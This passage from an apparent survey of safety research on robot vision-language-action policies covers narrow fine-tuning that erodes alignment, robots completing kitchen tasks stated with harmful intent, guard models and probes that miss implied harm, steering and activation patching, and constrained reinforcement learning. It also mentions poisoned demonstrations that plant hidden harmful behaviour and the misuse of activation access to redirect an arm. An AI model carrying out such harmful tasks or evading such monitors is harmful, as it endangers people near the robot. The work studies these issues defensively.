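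To separate the effect of LoRA from that of writing movements as words, the researchers trained a second version with LoRA that wrote its digits in reserved tokens. It answered image questions about as well as VLM2VLA, so LoRA was the main reason the model kept its knowledge. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less forgetting with LoRA. Writing movements as words helped the robot use that knowledge. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, a real arm succeeded in 60% of trials with VLM2VLA and 30% with the reserved-token version. VLM2VLA also followed instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi much more often than OpenVLA did.

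VLM2VLA is slow, typically taking 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements, and its policy can shift the robot's hand but not rotate it. Hancock and colleagues tested general knowledge, not harmful requests, so we don't know whether the method preserves the harm signal.

### Small updates can still undo safety training

Using LoRA does not by itself protect safe behaviour. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 examples, each pairing a photograph of a face with a question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then tested the model on unrelated material, giving it 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only prompts, three times each. A second model rated each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the worst of the three ratings counted.

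Fine-tuning at rank 128 raised the average score on the photograph questions from 1.4 to 70.7, compared with 41.2 on the text-only prompts. At rank 8, the score was 39.1 on the photograph questions and 1.2 on the text-only prompts, so a safety test in text alone would have found almost nothing wrong. The paper reports the same photograph score and margin of error when only 10% of the training examples were harmful, so one of these two results may be a mistake.

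Neither attempted repair fully worked. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another domain lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering the activations away from the learned direction lowered it to 50.4 at best, and steering at the same strength in a different layer lowered it only to 69.1.

This experiment shows that a small update on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on other subjects. It doesn't show that robot training makes a model malicious, because robot demonstrations are mostly harmless. But someone could tamper with them. Li and colleagues warn that altering a small share of the demonstrations can give a robot a hidden harmful behaviour without affecting its normal performance, and that fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't prevent this.

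### Ordinary tasks with harmful reasons

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, by Sripad Karne and Arjun Balaji (October 2026), tests the harm signal directly by keeping the task and scene the same and changing only the stated reason for the request. In HazardArena, the safe and unsafe tasks involved different objects or surroundings.

The researchers chose five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on the stove. For each one, a language model wrote 15 reasons that would make the task harmful to a person or an animal. It worded every reason in three ways:

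- implied: the reader has to infer the harm from the circumstances;
- stated as fact: the text says that the harm will happen;
- announced: the speaker says that the harm is the goal.

Each reason also had a harmless control of similar length, and the task was worded identically in all four versions. Two language models checked the results, and 51 of the 75 reasons passed. For the robot runs, the researchers used seven reasons per task and five starting layouts, which gave 175 runs per version.

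π0.5 completed 97.1% of the control runs. With harmful reasons it completed 95.4% when the harm was implied, 96.6% when it was stated as fact and 95.4% when it was announced. Even an open declaration of harmful intent had almost no effect on what the robot did.

This was not because π0.5 ignores its instructions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced the instructions in the same set of kitchen tasks with random sentences, and the policy's success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The set contains ten tasks, so 11.7% is close to the rate expected from choosing a task at random. π0.5 evidently uses the part of the instruction that names the task, but the reason given for the task doesn't change what it does.

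OpenVLA-OFT failed whenever the instruction included a reason, even a harmless one. It completed the plain task in 19 of 20 runs, but none of the 560 runs with a reason attached, which included the harmless controls. The policy could handle 20 meaningless filler words or a harmless phrase of three or four words, but it failed when given a harmless reason of 12 to 14 words. Its training data paired each task with a single fixed instruction, so it included no reasons. Without the harmless controls, these failures would have looked like perfect refusal.

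### What the guard models flagged

Neither policy responded to the harm, so a separate check would have to catch it. Karne and Balaji ran three guard models, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, on the text of all 51 reasons in each version. A guard scores each text and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. Two annotators also judged 200 sampled instructions without knowing which version they were reading. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each guard flagged or that the annotators considered harmful.

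| Version | Human annotators | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless control | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm implied | 82 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm stated as fact | 96 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Harm announced | 100 | 92 | 94 | 98 |

When the harm was implied, π0.5 completed the task without the guard flagging it in 87 to 95% of runs, depending on the guard. The human annotators' results suggest that the intent was usually clear enough to notice, but they are an imperfect standard because the annotators agreed with each other only moderately and saw harm in 10% of the controls.

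A threshold chosen for chat might be wrong for robots, so the researchers reset it using 71 harmless robot instructions. When each guard was allowed two false alarms on these instructions, the share of runs missed fell to between 14 and 31% for harm stated as fact, but was still 50 to 70% for implied harm. Allowing seven false alarms lowered the share for implied harm to between 13 and 62%, but Qwen3Guard then also flagged 13 of the 51 controls. Resetting the threshold therefore helps with plainly stated harm, but catching more implied harm brings many more false alarms.

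gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a larger guard that reasons about a written policy before deciding, did no better on subtle wording. It flagged at most one of the 51 implied reasons.

The weakness comes from the guards, not the robot setting. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that in chat, the same guards also flag fewer requests as the wording becomes less explicit, and that retraining Qwen3Guard on several wordings of each request greatly improved it. A chat model can still refuse some of the requests a guard misses, but these VLAs carry them out.

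### Guards that examine the scene

Many physical dangers can't be judged from an instruction alone. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a plant above a power strip. Watering the plant is dangerous, but moving the power strip away is not. Their guard model therefore takes an image and a proposed action, classifies the pair as risky or safe, and identifies the hazard. They trained versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 15,100 such pairs, including cases where a hazard is present but the action avoids it.

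On 329 real scenes, eleven open general-purpose models with 1 to 235 billion parameters scored between 16% and 50% on the yes-or-no question of whether the action was risky, which is no better than guessing. EMBGuard performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with fewer false alarms.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, attribute such errors to models looking at the wrong part of the picture. For example, microwaving food is dangerous if the container is metal, but a model may overlook the container or treat every microwave as a hazard. HomeGuard first marks the objects the robot will handle and anything nearby that could interfere, then judges the risk. This raised accuracy at identifying risks by about 31% over its 4-billion-parameter base model and 42% over its 8-billion-parameter one, and reduced false alarms for both.

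These guards look for hazards in the scene, but in the implied-harm study the danger came from the speaker's purpose. A camera image of a stove doesn't show why someone wants it on. Karne and Balaji therefore doubt that examining the scene would be enough. They suggest that guards need to reason about an action's consequences, though they did not test a guard that does this.

### The signal inside the policy

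A probe might do better than a guard because it uses the policy's own activations. Karne and Balaji averaged the activations over each instruction's tokens and trained a linear probe to separate announced harm from the harmless controls. They tested it on all three wordings, using a task the probe hadn't been trained on. They did this at each stage of building two robot policies. One went from Llama-2-7B to the vision-language model Prismatic-7B to OpenVLA-OFT, and the other from Gemma 2B to PaliGemma-3B to π0.5.

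They measured the results by AUROC, another name for AUC. In the language models and vision-language models the separation was almost perfect. After robot training, AUROC was lower by these amounts:

| From vision-language model to robot policy | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B to OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| PaliGemma-3B to π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

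A fall from 1 to 0.8 means the probe now ranks the harmless instruction above the harmful one in one pair out of five. The loss was largest for implied harm, which the text guards also miss. Co-training on web data may have helped π0.5 keep the signal for announced harm, but it did not do so for implied harm.

As a monitor, the probe on π0.5 flagged only 12 to 16% of harmful instructions. The rate was this low even for announced harm, for which AUROC had hardly fallen, so the threshold must be part of the problem. The researchers aimed for 1% false alarms but had only 40 to 47 harmless instructions for setting each threshold. To be flagged, an instruction had to score higher than all of these, so one harmless instruction with an unusually high score could raise the threshold. The AUROC figures are better evidence about the signal than these flag rates.

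Even the AUROC figures may not measure harm alone. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 0.97 for implied harm, 0.99 for harm stated as fact and 1.00 for announced harm, so the probes on the original models may have relied largely on vocabulary. Vocabulary cannot explain the fall in AUROC after robot training, because every model received the same text. But robot training may have weakened the model's representation of everything outside the task, including harmless details, rather than harm specifically. Controls that use the same words as the harmful versions would help to settle this.

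The information may not have disappeared either. Probes on the layers closest to the input still reached 0.96 to 1.00 for both robot policies, but Karne and Balaji excluded the first quarter of the layers because activations there mostly reflect which words are present. Deeper in the network, the harm may still be represented in a form a linear probe can't detect, or in layers their search didn't select.

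Both policies had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks that includes the kitchen, so the study can't separate the effects of this last, narrow step from those of robot training in general. The last step could matter a great deal, since in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube were enough to make a policy follow instructions less and rely more on the camera. Probing π0.5 before its LIBERO training would show how much of the loss came earlier.

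A strong signal would not guarantee safe movements. Jiang and colleagues found that probes could identify the object named in an instruction almost perfectly. Yet when the instruction named a different object from the one π0.5 had learned to associate with the scene, the robot still went for the associated object in 86.5% of runs.

### Danger in the camera image

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for a signal of visible danger in the activations of three VLAs (VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA). They showed the models about 1,500 videos in which a robot causes harm at home, for example by starting a kitchen fire, always with the instruction "complete the household task". For each video, they measured how much the activations changed between frames, compared with the changes in calm scenes.

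The changes were largest at the moment the harm became visible, and stronger in the vision and language parts of the models than in the part that generates movements. But a fire or a falling mug also changes the image abruptly. When Vo and Phung controlled for motion and appearance, the difference in the vision and language parts shrank to about a third of its original size. Much of the apparent response to danger was therefore a response to visual change.

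The models' first movements were mostly towards the danger. The exception was X-VLA, which on one of the two video collections moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often. Vo and Phung did not measure movements in the calm scenes, so the models may have been reaching for objects they would have reached for anyway.

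## Interpretability tools inside robot policies

Probes can't show how a robot policy uses the information it contains, so researchers have also changed the activations of vision-language-action models (VLAs) and observed how the robot behaves. The results are harder to judge than in chat models. A person can read a chat model's answer in seconds, but testing a change to a robot policy takes complete runs of a task, called rollouts, in which every movement alters the next camera image.

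### Steering speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a method that needs no robot data to find what to steer. VLAs are built from transformers, networks whose layers each have an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The output of the feed-forward part is a weighted sum:

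FFN(x) = f₁(x) · w₁ + f₂(x) · w₂ + …

Each w is a value vector, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. Each f(x) is the activation of one neuron on input x. A value vector has the same format as the activations from which the model computes its next token, so one can convert it directly into token probabilities to see which words it makes more likely. For example, one value vector in PaliGemma makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely.

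Robot training left much of this structure in place. Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0, which is built on it, and looked for a common theme among each vector's top 30 tokens. They found themes about equally often in both models. They estimated that robot training had rewired fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predict movements. So a VLA can fail at ordinary questions about images, as OpenVLA and π0.5 did, and still have many neurons associated with recognisable words.

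To steer the robot, the researchers chose a cluster of neurons with related words, such as "fast" and "quickly", and held their activations at a constant value α regardless of the input. They first tested this with the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, using clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and values of α from 2 to 20. The robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average, and up to 148.5% further, with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations across settings, so in at least one setting the choice of cluster made almost no difference. In a separate test with "up" neurons, those from the later half of the network moved the hand about twelve times as far as those from the earlier half.

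The physical test used a UR5 robot arm and π0-FAST, a 3-billion-parameter version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at three heights and a toy seal at three speeds, with instructions that mentioned neither height nor speed. They steered it with six neurons at α = 10, in ten rollouts per condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, while the "high" and "fast" neurons produced movements similar to those without steering. Adding the same words to the instruction had less effect than steering.

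The researchers measured the slowdown in the movements the policy proposed, not in the arm's actual motion. To compare conditions fairly, they computed the movements for every condition but had the arm execute only the unsteered ones.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering with word-related neurons could change which target a robot chose, rather than how it moved. They told a real arm controlled by π0.5 to "approach the chips" and steered with neurons for red or yellow. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those from random neurons, whereas naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. This kind of steering has had some success in changing how a robot moves, but it did not reliably control where the robot went in this test.

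### Copying one task into another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extended activation patching to whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A in scene A. They then ran the policy on task B in scene B and replaced its activations at every time step:

H_B(t, ℓ) ← H_A(t, ℓ)

H denotes the activations that layer ℓ passes on at time t. In π0.5, the researchers replaced them in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that represent future movements.

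Suppose task A was to put a can of soup in a basket. If the copied activations represent that task as a concept, the policy should combine them with the new scene and move the arm to wherever the soup is there. If they represent a particular movement, the arm should go to where the soup stood in scene A.

To measure which run the robot followed, Grant and colleagues compared its movement at each step with the movements from the two original runs, using cosine similarity:

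Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

If the movement has a similarity of 0.9 to A's and 0.2 to B's, Δ is 0.7 and the step counts as an override. Steps with Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties and are left out. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps on which the robot's movement was more similar to A's than to B's.

| Model | Rollouts | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
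| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% |

Leaving out ties raises the rate substantially for some models. With ties included, it stays at 99.6% for π0.5 but falls to 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 39.5% for X-VLA. For GR00T N1.5, a measure based on the velocity of the robot's hand gives 6.7%.

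The lower rates are also close to what chance would produce. When Grant and colleagues injected a random direction of the same size into π0.5, the override rate was 50%, because an aimless movement is about equally likely to resemble either task. SmolVLA's 52.1% is therefore weak evidence of redirection, although the rate reached 78.6% when the researchers injected only into its action expert. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the design of that expert, whose layers alternate between taking input from the backbone and processing the planned movements. GR00T N1.5's rate ranged from 85.6% on tasks that share a scene to 33.3% on long tasks. The injection made both models fail at task B but didn't consistently make them perform task A.

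### Physical trials and what they establish

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, a larger arm, with a π0.5 model fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. They swapped activations between two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. With the stacking activations, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials even though the instruction was about the toy. With the toy activations and the stacking instruction, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never performed the wrong task when no activations were injected, and did so once in 48 trials when random directions were injected.

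The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, even if the spot was empty. If a different block was there, the arm picked up that one. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. A policy guided by the concept of "the grey block" would have gone to the block's new position, so the copied activations must specify a movement to a location.

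This result is partly due to the researchers injecting activations into the last two layers, which leaves almost no later computation that could use the current camera image to correct the movement. In simulation, the model reproduced the recorded action exactly when Grant and colleagues also reused the random numbers from which flow matching starts. Without injection, the real policy did reach for the displaced object. The experiment therefore shows what the late activations represent, but not that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

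Other evidence does suggest that π0.5 depends heavily on familiar positions. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which Grant and colleagues cite, moving the objects cut its success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own tests, changing the object's name in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the arm ended up. On one long task, π0.5 failed with all 25 starting layouts in one range but succeeded with 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the two neighbouring ranges.

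### Instructions that are present but hardly used

Linear probes on the later layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in all five VLAs. Yet the instruction often had little effect on what the robot did. Grant and colleagues ran the policies with an empty instruction on two sets of simulated tasks. In one set, the objects in view largely reveal the task. In the other, ten tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't reveal which one to do.

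| Model | Task evident from the scene: normal instruction | Task evident from the scene: empty instruction | Shared scene: normal instruction | Shared scene: empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

These figures count only the intended task, so they are compatible with Jang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 nearly always completed some task when the instruction was empty. SmolVLA was an exception to the pattern, succeeding in 89.2% of runs on the first set with a normal instruction and in none with an empty one.

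Imitation training may explain why a robot can ignore an instruction that a probe detects in its activations. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, the image alone is enough to predict the movement, so the policy can fit the demonstrations without learning to link the movement to the words. The backbone still processes the words, which leaves traces in its activations. A probe can detect those traces even if later layers don't use them to control the robot.

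When π0.5 was told "do not" followed by a task, it still completed the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 for the ordinary instruction in the same experiment. Demonstrations show robots doing what the instruction names, so the policy has probably had no chance to learn how "not" should change its movements.

### A direction for the goal

The instruction can still control the robot, and Grant and colleagues found where in the model it does so. When they replaced the instruction with a string of function words of the same length, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 runs. They then averaged the difference between the activations for the real instruction and for the filler, much as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction. Adding this direction in an early layer of π0.5's PaliGemma backbone raised the count to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. Adding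 a random direction instead gave 6 completed runs, and adding a direction computed for another task gave 2.

This is better evidence that the policy has a concept of the task than anything in the action expert, because the policy still has to compute the movement from the current scene. Together with the injection experiments, it suggests that the backbone selects the goal and the expert produces a specific movement.

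The method didn't work unchanged in other models. In SmolVLA, a single direction failed in all 150 runs, although copying the full activations for the instruction worked in 44 of 50. GR00T N1.5 needed a separate difference for each token position, which succeeded in 93 of 100 runs. In OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone and expert, the same approach succeeded in 8 of 30 runs, barely more than the 6 with filler alone. All of these edits supplied a goal where there was none. Grant and colleagues didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction, which a safety intervention against a harmful request would need to do.

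### When a good reconstruction ruins the policy

R² can be a badly misleading score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in robot policies. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how closely its features reconstruct the original activations, and R² is a common way to measure this. It is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, where 1 is perfect.

Grant and colleagues trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). One processed each action token's activations separately, and the other processed the average over all the action tokens. They then ran the policies with the SAEs' reconstructions in place of the original activations.

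| Model | Success without an SAE | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

In π0.5, averaging activations across the 50 action tokens nearly eliminated success, even though the SAE's R² was above 0.95. The tokens represent successive moments, such as approaching an object, grasping it and letting go. If three of these moments have activations of 1, 2 and 3, an SAE can reproduce their average of 2 perfectly, but putting it back gives 2, 2 and 2, so the policy can no longer distinguish the moments. The other three models still worked after averaging, which suggests that their activations differ less between positions.

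Success can also fall without averaging. Jin and colleagues processed every token separately, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that captured 99.9% of the variation in layer 16 of OpenVLA still reduced success from 68% to zero. In layer 31, the last layer, success was 34.8%. In π0.5, success stayed above 95% in every layer they tested.

The difference probably comes from how the two models produce movements. OpenVLA chooses one interval for each dimension of a movement. If two intervals score 5.1 and 5.0, an error of 0.2 can change the choice, and each choice affects the next token in the command. Failed rollouts typically ended with the robot almost motionless. The camera image then stopped changing, so the model kept producing the same output. π0.5 produces continuous values, so a small error usually causes only a small deviation.

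An R² score mostly reflects whatever varies most in the activations, but the small part that the reconstruction misses may determine when the gripper closes. The score also doesn't capture how a robot's errors carry over into its next observation. The better test is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and check whether the robot can still do its tasks, although this takes many more rollouts.

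### Finding features through events

Jin and colleagues looked for robot features tied to recognisable events, such as a grasp or a release, because reading texts doesn't help to interpret a feature that is active during a movement with no name. They found key moments automatically by reducing the path of the robot's hand to a few points joined by straight lines. They then grouped similar moments from different rollouts and ranked features by how sharply their activation changed around those moments.

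To test a feature, they switched it off while leaving everything else in place:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here h is the original activations, z is the list of features, z′ is the same list with one feature set to zero, and Dec turns features back into activations. The formula adds only the difference, so it keeps the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The results depended on the model and on the part of it that the researchers changed:

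- **OpenVLA, last layer.** Switching off one of the five features most closely tied to events cut success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Features chosen for high activity gave about 64%, and random ones 68.7%.
- **π0.5, backbone.** No ranking lowered average success by more than 2.8 percentage points.
- **π0.5, action expert.** Features from every ranking except the random one cut average success from 96.4% to 15.2% or less. Random features left it between 73.0 and 95.7%.

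The event-based ranking was useful in OpenVLA, but in π0.5's action expert it worked no better than choosing the most active features. Switching off a feature chosen for one task reduced performance on another task about as much, which suggests that many of the features are involved in movement generally rather than in particular tasks.

Changing a feature's strength could also alter a movement without making the task fail. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature in the action expert by 1.5, π0.5 lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and succeeded in all 30 trials. In another task, a different feature added 7.2 cm, and all 20 trials succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample, not the event ranking.

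### Retraining selected parts of a policy

SAE features can also guide retraining. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used them against a common error they call state hallucination, in which a robot acts as if something has happened when it hasn't. For example, the robot closes its gripper on empty air, moves the empty gripper across the table and opens it over the bowl.

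They sorted rollouts into failures with hallucination, other failures and successes without hallucination, then scored each feature by its average peak activation in the three groups:

score = hallucinated failures − ½ · (clean successes + other failures)

A feature with averages of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.6. After adjusting the scores to avoid features that also appear in successes, the researchers chose five features to suppress and five to strengthen because they were associated with success. Each was tied to a region of the image, such as the gripper. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy with LoRA until its activations changed accordingly, so nobody has to intervene while the robot runs.

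Averaged over OpenVLA and π0.5 in simulation, the share of rollouts with a hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and the share of tasks completed without one rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. On a real Franka arm, the corresponding success rate rose by 20 percentage points over 50 rollouts. The policies kept 89% of the behaviour that had already been correct. A cruder method, which trained the policies to avoid the movements from the failed rollouts, left OpenVLA unable to complete any task.

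Most of the improvement came from suppressing the unwanted features, since the rate of success without hallucination still reached 48.3% when the researchers didn't strengthen the other features. The results don't include a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on successful rollouts, which would show how much the SAE contributes beyond extra training.

In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) chose which attention heads to retrain. Heads are the parallel units in a layer's attention component. They call the method Robotic Steering, although it retrains the model and does not alter activations while the robot runs. Using 20 demonstrations of a task, they matched every moment to the moments in other demonstrations where a head's activations were most similar. If the robot had moved similarly at those moments,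 this was evidence that the head contained information relevant to the task. They selected the best 20 of the backbone's 144 heads and trained only part of each, along with the associated feed-forward layers.

On a real arm with π0.5, the method beat LoRA applied to all heads in four of five tasks, while training 75 million parameters instead of 1.8 billion. It placed a cube in a bowl in 80% of trials, compared with 65% for LoRA, but was slightly worse at pressing a button. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so a gap of 10 percentage points is four trials. The selected heads alone were not enough. When Mitra and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers, success at putting a marker in a mug was 10%, compared with 80% for the full method.

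### A shortcut for activation patching

Exact activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients, which measure how quickly the output error changes when an activation changes slightly:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

If an activation differs by 2 between the runs and the gradient is −0.3, the estimated effect on the error is −0.6. The estimate assumes that the error changes at the same rate across the whole difference. If the error stays flat at first and then drops sharply, the gradient at the starting point is zero and the estimate misses the effect entirely.

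*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared the two methods in the action-generating parts of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. It used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and corrupted each instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing a word with a more general term, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction.

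In GR00T N1.7, the shortcut agreed closely with exact patching (a correlation of 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement), but in π0.5 there was almost no correlation (0.089). The worst errors came from reversed directions. In several layers, the shortcut estimated an effect near zero where exact patching found a large one. Leaving these cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097. The shortcut therefore needs checking against exact patching in each new robot model before anyone uses it to find the layers that matter.

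Both models reacted strongly when directions in the instructions were reversed or text was missing, but much less when the instructions were reworded or named an absent object. This fits Jang and colleagues' observation that robots started moving even when told to handle something that wasn't there. Wulff and Cangelosi measured the error against the original demonstration and never ran the robots, so their results show that language affects the predicted movement, but not that the models interpret it correctly.

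### From movement to harm

These experiments changed how fast and how high a robot moves, which familiar task it performs and how often it acts as if it were holding something. All used harmless tasks, and none tested whether a change inside the policy would make it refuse a dangerous task.

Häon and colleagues came closest to a finding about safety, though by accident. Three of the six neurons in their "slow" cluster for the UR5 arm favour the word "safe", and two in the "fast" cluster favour "risk". But the researchers measured only the size of the movements, and a robot can do something dangerous slowly, such as putting a power bank on a hot stove. We therefore don't know whether these neurons have anything to do with avoiding danger.

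A more direct test would look for a refusal direction in a robot policy. An ordinary VLA never refuses, so there are no refusals to compare with the tasks it carries out. Chen and colleagues trained a version of π0 to turn back from unsafe tasks, and it could provide the missing refusals. One could subtract this model's average activations on safe tasks from its average activations on the matching unsafe tasks, then add the difference to the backbone's activations during an unsafe task that the model had not learned to decline.

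The early layers would be a sensible place to start. Grant and colleagues' goal direction worked in layers 2 and 5 of π0.5's backbone, after pilot tests in layers 9 and 13 failed. Karne and Balaji's probes still worked in the early layers after robot training, but they may only have been detecting alarming words. A direction based on such words might stop a robot from doing harmless tasks, such as putting away a kitchen knife.

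Steering could itself be dangerous. In π0.5's action expert, Jin and colleagues found that the success rate fell from normal to almost zero over a narrow range of steering strengths, and that a badly chosen strength could make the arm unstable. On the real robot, they used only a limited range of strengths to protect the equipment and the people nearby. Grant and colleagues also warn that someone who can change a deployed policy's activations could misuse that access to redirect the arm without retraining the model.

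## Safety methods developed for robots

Engineers developed methods for keeping robots safe long before robots used language models. They use these methods to evaluate the states a robot reaches and the consequences of its movements, regardless of the instruction. For example, a robot can knock over a vase while following a harmless request to fetch a cup.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts test runs by whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a hard safety rule. This gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. A chat model's refusal corresponds to a safe failure, but a robot that abandons a task can fail unsafely, for example by dropping a glass.

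In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues divide defences by when they act. Some change the policy during training, for example by limiting violations or removing a behaviour. Others, such as monitors and physical fail-safes, work while the robot runs.

### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning normally trains a robot policy to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained learning adds a cost, which counts safety violations, and limits it:

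maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ b

A common way to solve this is to train the policy on a combined score:

score = reward − λ · (cost − b)

The weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit b and falls when it is below. Suppose b is 3, a reckless policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, and a careful one has a reward of 8 and a cost of 2. With λ = 0.1, the reckless policy scores 9.5 and the careful one 8.1. Because the reckless policy exceeds the limit, λ grows. At λ = 1, the scores are 5 and 9, so training now favours the careful policy.

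Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a mobile robot in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both ("fetch"). Each violation, such as getting stuck in a corner, touching an active stovetop or knocking a knife off a table, added 1 to the run's cost. The researchers set the cost limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of policy for task success alone. The table gives success rates and the average cost per run.

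| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Reward with cost as a penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Cost limit (SafeVLA) | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

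SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. The training scenes also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in single rooms without the planned hazards, its safety cost on the search task was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

They also gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that led to failure in nearly every run. FLaRe's average cost was then 71.7, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA, which tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it succeeds, but their statistics support this only weakly. Cost and success were still negatively correlated (−0.18, p = 0.014), and the researchers discounted the link because their threshold was p < 0.01.

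SafeVLA concerns how a robot carries out a task. Its instructions were ordinary, and none of its safety penalties depended on why someone wanted an object. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a robot would refuse to fetch a knife for an attacker.

### When an average hides the worst runs

An expected cost is an average over many runs. A policy that causes no violations in 99 runs and 100 violations in the next still meets a limit of 1. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticise SafeVLA for this and propose estimating, for each state, whether the robot can still stay safe. They start from a safety margin ℓ, which is positive in a safe state and negative once a violation occurs. Leaving out a discount for later moments, the value of a state s is:

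V(s) = max over policies ( min over future moments ℓ )

The minimum is the smallest margin during a run, and the maximum is taken over policies to find the one that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. If a robot is one metre from a wall and needs two metres to brake, its current margin is still positive, but V is already negative.

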